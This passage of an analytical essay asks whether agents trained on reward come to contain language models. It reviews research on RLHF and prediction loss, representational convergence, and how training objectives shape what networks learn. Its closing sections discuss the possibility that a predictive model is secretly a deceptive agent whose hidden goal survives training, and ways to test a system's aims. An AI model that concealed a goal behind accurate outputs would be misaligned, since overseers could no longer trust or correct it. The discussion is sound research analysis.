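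There is older and more reliable evidence that the brain is sensitive to how predictable a word is. The N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word, is larger when the word is unexpected. According to *Linguistics and human brain* (2026), researchers can predict its size from the word's surprisal, which is $-\log_2 p$ for a word with probability $p$. But because the response comes after the word, it could mean either that the brain had given the word a low probability in advance or only that an unusual word takes more work to fit into the sentence.

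The brain may still predict upcoming words, but the most direct evidence that it does has a simpler explanation. As with probes, finding information about the next word in a system's activity doesn't show that the system predicted that word.

### What people can show about reward

People are not goal-trained agents in the sense the claim requires. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain learns by predicting what will happen and correcting its mistakes. If the theory is right, a child learns language partly by prediction, and people are closer to Dynalang, which learned to predict text and used its predictions to act, than to an agent trained on reward. Evidence that the brain predicts words would then be weak evidence that reward leads to prediction. If the brain learns little by prediction, people are a better test, but there is less reason to think they contain a language model.

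Children also learn from much more than reward. As Oh and Linzen note, most people learn that bananas are yellow by seeing bananas, whereas a model trained only on text has to read about it. Parents also demonstrate, correct and repeat, and children imitate them.

A long-standing theory holds that children are born with the core of human language. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) reviews recent computational work that challenges this theory by showing that a system can learn from experience some language functions that researchers once thought unlearnable. Even if this work is right, evolution has still given children brains that learn language from relatively few words.

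A defender of the claim could reply that natural selection keeps whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce, and has no separate objective of predicting anything. If it produced brains that learn by prediction, then training on a goal can produce a predictor. This is a reasonable argument, but natural selection searched over whole populations for very many generations, and it produced a way of learning from experience. Training one network on reward is a much narrower process.

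### Preference training and prediction

Chatbots make a cleaner test than people in one respect, because researchers can examine the same system before and after it learns from reward. Chatbots usually learn from reward through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They collect people's judgements about which of its answers are better, then train it to produce answers that people prefer.

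In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with their RLHF versions. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent news and conversations with chatbots. The RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting text than their base models, even for the conversations, which are much closer to what an RLHF model learns to produce.

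A model can have a high perplexity just because it is overconfident. Suppose people use four wordings of a notice equally often, and a chatbot learns that its judges like one of them best. It raises the probability of that wording from 25 to 97 percent and gives 1 percent to each of the others. Its perplexity for the choice of wording then rises from 4 to about 32 on notices that people write, but falls to about 1.2 on notices that it writes itself.

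To check for this, Li and colleagues also tested the models on a version of the task that ignores probabilities. A model had to rank possible final words for a story passage, and its score was the number of wrong words it ranked above the right one. Overconfidence alone wouldn't change the ranking.

| Llama 2 model | Exact matches | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
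| 7 billion parameters, RLHF | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Both RLHF models ranked words less accurately than their base models did. But the larger model's number of exact matches hardly changed, and it mostly got worse at ordering the less likely words. That ordering is of little use to an agent trying to write one good answer.

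These models became more useful as assistants while their predictions got worse, which is evidence against the idea that better use of language always brings better prediction. But a model that predicts the exact word two-thirds of the time is still a very good predictor, so Li and colleagues didn't find a skilled chatbot without a language model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because developers usually train a chatbot on example answers before training it on preferences.

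### Why acting might make prediction worse

Li and colleagues think the loss is more than an accident of one training method. A system that writes a long answer has to continue from the words it has already written. Planning for thousands of possible continuations is hard, so the system can make planning easier by limiting itself to a few that it can predict. A language model can't do this, because it has to account for everything other people might write.

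Li and colleagues gave 80 prompts to the models and collected 100 answers to each. On average, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in about 60 percent of the RLHF model's answers. Whole phrases recurred in the same order across answers, with more varied text between them. The researchers call these phrases "anchor spans" and compare them to an outline. The base models' answers lacked this structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model gave about equally varied answers overall.

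The RLHF models were also very good at predicting their own writing. On text it had generated, an RLHF model gave its top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. A linear probe could also predict the next few tokens of a model's own answer better from an RLHF model's internal activity than from a base model's. On text written by people, the RLHF models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did, so overconfidence doesn't fully explain their trouble with human text.

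This is good evidence that preference training makes a model's writing more predictable to itself, but weaker evidence that models need this predictability to plan. The repeated phrases could also appear because the people judging the answers like them, or because the training examples contain them. The argument that the trade-off is unavoidable also assumes that the network has a fixed capacity. A large enough network could keep a full model of other people's text and use a narrower policy for its own. Li and colleagues suggest building systems that call a separate predictor when they need one.

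If they are right about planning, reward makes the agent better at predicting its own writing and not other people's, which is a different kind of prediction from the one in the claim.

### Skills that are lost and skills that are only hidden

A model can stop showing a skill without losing it. The skill is lost only if the model's parameters no longer contain what the skill requires. For example, a chatbot that always writes the same notice might still be able to produce the other three wordings after a short instruction or a little extra training.

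Li and colleagues tested this by further training the base and RLHF models on next-token prediction, using the same kinds of text as in the comparison. If preference training had only hidden the skill, the RLHF models should have caught up quickly, but they stayed behind, even on conversations with chatbots. Li and colleagues conclude only that the skill is not trivial to recover, and leave open whether it is still in the network.

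The base models got the same extra training, so the RLHF models had to improve faster to catch up. They might have caught up with more training. It would be useful to compare both with a network of the same design that had never learned to predict text. An RLHF model would almost certainly relearn far faster than that network, since it can already predict most of what comes next. In that sense, much of the original skill must have survived.

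Li and colleagues' probes provide only limited evidence on this question. They predicted the RLHF model's text from the base model's activity better than they predicted the base model's text from the RLHF model's activity. The RLHF model may have lost information, but the difference could also arise because a base model's text is more varied and so harder to predict. A fairer test would fit the same probe to both models and use it to predict the same text written by people. If the probe did equally well on both, the middle version of the claim would still hold for the RLHF model, whatever its own output looked like.

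How much of the network the reward changes also matters. In an extreme case, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers in a model with 7 billion parameters. Setting those numbers back to their original values would recover the original language model exactly, so any ability the trained model stops showing isn't permanently lost. Most developers let training change far more of the network, and then there may be no simple way to recover the original.

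But the number of parameters that change doesn't measure how much skill is left. A small change near the output could make a model write the same word forever without erasing anything it learned about language. Its predictions could also stay the same after a large change that rearranges the whole network. Researchers therefore have to test the skill directly, in both the model's output and its internal activity.

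Li and colleagues' results may also not carry over to today's reasoning models, which learn largely from whether they solve a problem. Preference training acts directly on how a chatbot writes, because the people who judge its answers react to the wording. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the wording. It might damage prediction less, because it doesn't favour particular phrases, or more, because it doesn't stop the writing from drifting away from anything a person would write. The writing of Sorokin and colleagues' Crafter agents drifted in this way. Developers can limit the drift by penalising a model for moving too far from its original predictions, but this partly trains it to remain a language model.

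## What the data fixes and what the objective fixes

A chatbot starts from a network that has already learned to predict text, so it can't show what an agent trained from scratch to achieve goals would learn. Suppose instead that two untrained networks of the same design read the same notices. One learns to predict the notices, and the other learns to use them to earn reward. If what a network learns depends mostly on its data, the two should become similar, and a goal-trained agent might model language even if the argument from the four premises fails. If it depends mostly on the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to raise or lower, the two could have little in common.

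### Models that reproduce their data

*The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023) draws on almost a year at OpenAI training generative models, which produce new examples of the kind of data they learned from, such as images. It reports that nearly every model with enough parameters and training time ends up behaving the same way if trained on the same dataset. Image generators with two very different designs produced the same images. Diffusion models, which start from noise and gradually remove it, also produced the same images as models that build an image piece by piece. According to the post, the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and everything else only affects how efficiently it learns that behavior.

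The post contains no measurements, but there is a good reason to expect something like this. If $p(x)$ is the true probability of a text $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability that a model gives it, the model's average prediction error is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is never negative, and it is 0 only when $q = p$. Every predictor therefore has the same target, $p$, whatever its design. Other generative models are trained with different measures of error, but they are also trained to match the data.

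Reward sets no such target. In the earlier example with 12 rooms and four wordings, an ideal predictor has to give each of the 48 notices its true probability, but the robot only has to go to the right room. The post lists design, training settings and choice of optimiser as things that don't matter, but every model it names learned to reproduce its data, so the post is not evidence about agents trained on reward.

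It is also about outputs, and two models can produce the same images through different internal computations. An agent doesn't have a fixed dataset, because its policy affects what it reads. A robot that walks past the notice never sees the words. Someone could count the rewards as part of the data, but then the same text with a different reward would be a different dataset, and "the data decides" would no longer be a claim about the objective.

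A related argument holds that the data mainly determines the shape of scaling laws, the regular curves along which prediction error falls as developers add parameters, data or computing power. On this view, a few patterns account for much of a text, and a long tail of others accounts for less and less. Networks learn the largest patterns first, and bigger networks learn more of the tail. The network's design affects how quickly the error falls, but any sufficiently flexible design should give a curve of the same general shape. This model is plausible but not established, since the mathematics behind it is clearest for linear networks, which are much simpler than the ones in use.

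Even if the argument is right, the objective determines which of the patterns in the data are worth learning. A pattern counts as large here because learning it greatly reduces prediction error, and a different objective would rank the same patterns differently. For example, learning the verbs helps a predictor of the 48 notices but not the robot.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder proposal that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even when they are trained with different objectives or on different kinds of data.

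To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues gave both the same $n$ inputs and recorded each network's internal activity. For each input $i$, they found its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the $k$ other inputs that produced the most similar activity. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_1(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_2(i)|}{k}$$

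Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks represented images more similarly. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as similar. But the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong alignment.

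They suggested that networks converge because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks may also be better at finding the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. For an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event, they proved that certain learners must converge. These learners try to tell which observations occur near each other, and the similarity they assign to observations $a$ and $b$ approaches

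$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

plus a constant. This quantity measures how much more common $a$ is near $b$ than it is overall. It is the same whether the learner sees events as images or as words. However, the proof covers learners whose objective is to model their data, so it has the same gap as jbetker's observation.

Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that have to do well on many tasks, and they note that a system with a single purpose may do better with shortcuts. The parcel robot is such a system. One of their results also shows an effect of the objective. Vision models that had learned to match images with text were the most similar to language models, but the similarity decreased after further training to classify images.

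The 48 notices show how different two good representations of the same text can be. Suppose both networks have just read the verb. The robot needs only the room, so each notice's three nearest neighbours are the other three about the same room. An ideal predictor now needs only the verb, which determines the remaining words, so each notice's neighbours are among the 11 others with the same verb. No two notices share both room and verb, so the alignment score is 0, below the 3/47 expected by chance. Real networks usually retain more information than their task requires, so they would probably score higher.

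Later research has weakened the evidence for convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that several common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the scores that remain when captions are shuffled among the pictures. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports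 a link between performance and similarity only for the nearest-neighbour measure.

The agreement about neighbours is also coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison of images and captions with far more candidate neighbours. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 candidates, but 0.8 percent when there were 15 million. Two networks may share a neighbour in a small collection because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

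*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that looking for ten neighbours in a larger collection is a stricter test, so at least part of the drop comes from the collection's size. This is correct, and Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories. But next-token prediction depends on fine detail, so an agent could share a language model's broad categories and still predict poorly.

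Koepke and colleagues found much more stable agreement between models that learned from the same kind of data. This is encouraging for the claim, because the agent and the predictor both read text. However, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the objective strongly affects whether models that look alike on one dataset also look alike on others. A single comparison on familiar text could therefore make an agent seem more like a language model than it is.

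Another problem with using similarity as evidence is that models trained on the same data may become alike because they learn its quirks, not because they learn about the world (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that some of the reported alignment may reflect accidental correlations. Although quirks are a nuisance for the Platonic hypothesis, they are essential to premise 4, because a language model has to know how often people write "has" instead of "contains". Convergence on a shared model of reality wouldn't show that an agent had learned these frequencies.

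### The same text with different objectives

The most direct way to separate the two influences is to keep the text the same and change the objective. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this with recurrent networks and sentences from an English-German translation dataset. The networks had four objectives:

- predicting the next word;
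- translating the sentence into German;
- producing a neighbouring sentence from the text;
- reproducing the sentence itself.

Zhang and Bowman then froze the networks and trained probes to identify the part of speech and "supertag" of each word in new sentences. A supertag is a detailed label for how a word can combine with those around it, and there were 1,327 possible supertags.

The best results came from combining two language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. Trained on 1 million sentences, this pair did better than the translation network trained on 5 million and the other networks trained on 63 million. Part of the advantage may come from the test, because the probes had to label every word and a language model also gets feedback on every word.

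The translation network was only slightly worse, which gives premise 3 some support. The part that read English never had to predict English, but it still learned a lot of English grammar because this helped it translate. So a network can learn the regularities of a language through a task other than predicting it. But a translator needs almost everything in a sentence and is given the correct answer for every German word, while the parcel robot needs only one number and gets a score at the end.

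The networks that reproduced their input had a perplexity close to 1, which is almost perfect, but more training text didn't consistently improve what the probes could extract from them. The networks could copy words without learning how the words fit together.

Zhang and Bowman also tested an untrained network. When the probes were trained on all the examples, it was only 3 percentage points behind the best language models on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1 percent of the examples, it fell below every trained network. The probes had apparently memorised combinations of words and their labels, so the comparison is most reliable when the probes have few training examples.

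### Objectives that look meaningless

Alajrami and Aletras went further in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn* (2022), using objectives that seem unrelated to language. They trained five versions of BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, on the same books and Wikipedia articles.

One version learned to restore hidden words, and another learned to detect words that had been shuffled or replaced. A third predicted only the first character of each hidden word. The fourth predicted a number that Alajrami and Aletras calculated by adding up the numerical codes computers use for the hidden word's letters, dividing by 5 and taking the remainder. The codes for "the", for example, add up to 321, so the answer is 1. The fifth predicted a label from 0 to 4 that they had assigned at random.

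The table shows how often probes gave the right answer about new sentences. Guessing would be right about half the time on each task. The untrained network comes from earlier research, so that comparison is approximate.

| Training objective | Tense of the main verb | Subject singular or plural | Two neighbouring words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore hidden words | 88.5% | 87.4% | 86.5% |
| Detect changed words | 87.8% | 88.7% | 91.3% |
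| First character | 86.0% | 88.9% | 85.0% |
| Remainder of letter codes | 88.7% | 89.1% | 82.7% |
| Random label | 72.1% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| No training | 63.8% | 67.4% | 50.1% |

Alajrami and Aletras concluded that the data and the size of the network could matter more than the objective. The letter-code results seem to strongly support this, because nobody would expect arithmetic on spelling to teach grammar.

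But the task with letter codes is a text-prediction task in disguise. If $c$ is the visible text, the probability of remainder $r$ is

$$p(r \mid c) = \sum_{w \text{ with remainder } r} p(w \mid c)$$

where $w$ is a possible hidden word. To give the best forecast, the network has to know which words are likely to fill the gap and then add up their probabilities in five groups. The same is true of the first character. Both tasks give less information per word than ordinary prediction, but they reward the same knowledge.

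Only the random label has no connection to the hidden word. With it, the probes' accuracy was about 14 to 17 percentage points lower than with the letter codes, so the experiment also shows a large effect of the objective. The drop was much smaller in smaller networks. In a medium-sized version, the probes identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 84.3 percent accuracy for the random label and 85.3 percent for the letter codes. It is unclear why. The probes were themselves small networks trained on 100,000 sentences, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

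A network can therefore learn about language from a strange objective, as long as the right answer depends on the words. The reward for reading a notice depends on only some of its words, so an agent could learn shortcuts to earn it.

### Shortcuts in sentence classifiers

Networks can ignore grammar even when a task appears to require it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied networks that decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this example right by using the grammar, or by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

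In the standard training set, this shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 of the 2,419 sentence pairs where it applied, or 89 percent. McCoy and colleagues wrote a new test in which this shortcut and two narrower ones often failed. They tried four kinds of network that had all scored well on the standard test. When the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, the networks were right less than 10 percent of the time in most cases, although guessing would be right half the time.

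One of these networks, BERT, had learned to restore hidden words before it learned this task. Other research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, which it would need to do to tell who paid whom. But it scored 0 percent on examples that swapped the two, such as whether "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge". Word order was in the data, and the network could represent it, but training on the answers hadn't taught the network to use it here.

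Adding examples to the data that broke the shortcuts made the problem less severe, because it changed which strategies score well. The network's design also mattered, since a network that received each sentence's grammatical structure did better on some of the examples. For a goal-trained agent, variety in the text therefore has to affect the reward. Otherwise the agent can do as well with a shortcut, as the text-game agents did when they received meaningless codes in place of descriptions.

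### Two ways to learn from reward

Relatively few researchers have examined what reward-trained agents represent internally, according to *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two reward-based objectives by training one network with each to find a goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices. The networks had the same design up to their outputs, received the same pictures of the maze, and both learned to solve it.

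One network learned with DQN, which estimates the future reward from each action. The other learned with PPO, which mainly makes successful actions more likely. The DQN network had similar internal activity for places that have equivalent roles in the maze, such as matching points in two mirror-image branches. The PPO network had similar activity for places where the best action was the same. These groupings are quite different, since only 5 percent of pairs of places with the same best action also have equivalent roles.

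DQN and PPO also collect their experience differently, which might have explained the result. Halvagal and colleagues therefore tried a third method, which estimates future reward like DQN but learns from its own current behaviour like PPO. Its network resembled DQN's. They found broadly similar patterns when agents balanced a pole and played the video game Pong.

This is good evidence that the objective shapes how an agent organises its inputs, even when the task and the level of success are the same. Predicting text and earning reward differ more than these two methods do, so an agent and a predictor probably wouldn't organise the same text in the same way. But these were small networks that processed images. Two networks can also arrange the same information differently, so a probe might still read next-token probabilities from an agent that groups texts very differently from a language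 model.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains two identical networks from scratch on the same natural text, one to predict the text and the other only to earn reward from it.

### Accurate predictions without the law behind them

The objective and the data together may not determine a network's internal model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data. The simulated orbits followed Newton's laws, so a network that had learned those laws should have been able to apply them to a related problem.

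Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a small set of examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula the researchers found to match them was a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network could predict orbits without using Newton's law of gravity, as Kepler did before Newton discovered it.

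Their general method is to give a network many small invented tasks and see how it extends the answers to new inputs. Suppose each input belongs to some state of the world, and the correct answer in every invented task depends only on that state. For the case of yes-or-no answers, they measure

$$R = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{same state}), \qquad D = 1 - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{different states})$$

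A network that generalises according to those states should score highly on both. One that always gives the same answer has a perfect $R$ but a $D$ of 0. In the board game Othello, networks trained on sequences of moves tended to treat different boards as alike if the same next moves were legal. They had learned what the next-move task required better than they had learned the state of the game.

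This result is compatible with Shai and colleagues' finding that transformers tracked ideal belief states in detail. Shai and colleagues tested what information a linear map could extract, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it learns something new.

Researchers could also use the method to compare a predictor with a goal-trained agent. They could assign each of the 12 rooms a random "yes" or "no", show both networks a few labelled notices and see how they label the rest. A network that had organised the text by room would give "room seven hides today's box" the same label as "room seven has the parcel", while one that had organised it by verb would give that label to other notices that use "has".

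### Predicting text written by agents

The converse claim is that training on language leads to a model of goals. People write for reasons, and someone who knows what a writer is trying to do can predict the text better.

Suppose a language model reads a log of parcel deliveries. Each entry lists the room named on the notice and the room where a robot found the parcel. Half of such logs come from a building where a helpful person writes the notices and names the right room 90 percent of the time. The rest come from a building where a prankster writes them and names the right room 10 percent of the time. The log doesn't show who wrote the notices.

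Before the first delivery, the model should give the room on the notice a 50 percent chance of being right. If the first notice turns out to be right, the chance that the writer is helpful rises to 90 percent, and the chance that the next notice is right becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

After two correct notices, it is about 89 percent. To predict the log this well, the model has to track something equivalent to the writer's aim, although nobody trained it to recognise aims and it has no goal involving the parcel.

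A stronger version of the argument treats a language model as a simulator of whatever produces text. On this view, as prediction approaches perfection, a model has to capture people's beliefs, plans and reasoning, along with the world they write about. This is reasonable in the limit, but real models stop well short of it. Vafa and colleagues' planet experiment shows that a model can predict very well without learning the process behind the data. Different processes can also produce the same text, so even perfect prediction wouldn't always reveal which one was at work. In the delivery log, for example, a careless writer who gets most rooms wrong by accident leaves entries that look just like the prankster's.

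Training on text is more likely to produce models of goals than training on goals is to produce models of text. Prediction gives far more feedback than reward does. Writers' aims also affect a large share of tokens, while most facts about wording don't affect the robot's score.

### What language circuits show about aims

If both kinds of training lead to overlapping circuits, finding a language circuit is weak evidence of what a system is trying to do. Suppose half of all systems only predict text and half pursue goals. Suppose also that researchers would find language circuits in 95 percent of the predictors and 90 percent of the goal-pursuing systems. Finding one would then raise the chance that a system is a predictor from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. If only 20 percent of the goal-pursuing systems had such circuits, finding one would raise the chance to about 83 percent.

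The low figure would be realistic only if most goal-pursuing systems had learned from reward alone and the claim were false. Today's agents get their language circuits from pretraining, so finding those circuits tells us almost nothing about the agents' aims. Finding a circuit that represents goals is similarly weak evidence, because the circuit could belong to a system that pursues the goal or to one that represents the goal in order to predict someone else's writing.

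Accurate predictions also don't show whether a system only predicts text or has a goal of its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists, among the risks of relying on a predictive model, that it may really be a deceptive agent. Such an agent would predict text accurately because doing so served its goal. As long as it did, its outputs could be the same as those of a system that only predicts.

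A common reply is that gradient descent is unlikely to produce a system that first considers its own goal and then decides to predict the next token. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the training score. Considering the goal first is extra work, so according to this reply, training would remove that step and strengthen the part that predicts.

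This is a good argument against machinery that regularly makes predictions worse, but a weaker one against machinery that rarely affects the output. If a hidden goal adds 1 bit of error once in a million tokens, it raises the average error by only a millionth of a bit, and training may end before such a small effect matters. Large networks also have spare capacity, and the same parameters may serve both the prediction and the goal, so that no small change removes the goal without making predictions worse. Training can leave useless information in place for a long time, as it did in Lambrechts and colleagues' agents.

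But a hidden goal that could survive wouldn't necessarily appear. Someone who expects one has to explain why training would produce it when a simpler predictor scores just as well. The mirror argument offers a partial explanation, because a model that predicts people already contains machinery for representing goals and pursuing them on those people's behalf. The model would still have to start using that machinery to pursue a goal of its own, and training on text prediction doesn't obviously reward that change.

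The same reply applies to the goal-trained agent. If training favours whatever serves its objective, reward should teach the agent only the parts of language that help it. This fits the shortcuts that McCoy and colleagues found, the different representations that Halvagal and colleagues found, and the results of Li and colleagues, whose chatbots became worse at predicting text after preference training. The reply therefore makes both a hidden agent inside a predictor and a full language model inside a goal-trained agent less likely.

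To learn about a system's aims, researchers would have to change the situation so that prediction and reward require different behaviour. They could make one wording of the notices much more common without changing where the parcels are. A predictor should adjust its probabilities, while the robot should behave as before. Or they could keep the text the same and move the reward to the room opposite the one named on the notice. The predictor would have nothing new to learn, but an agent that pursues the reward should start going to the opposite room.
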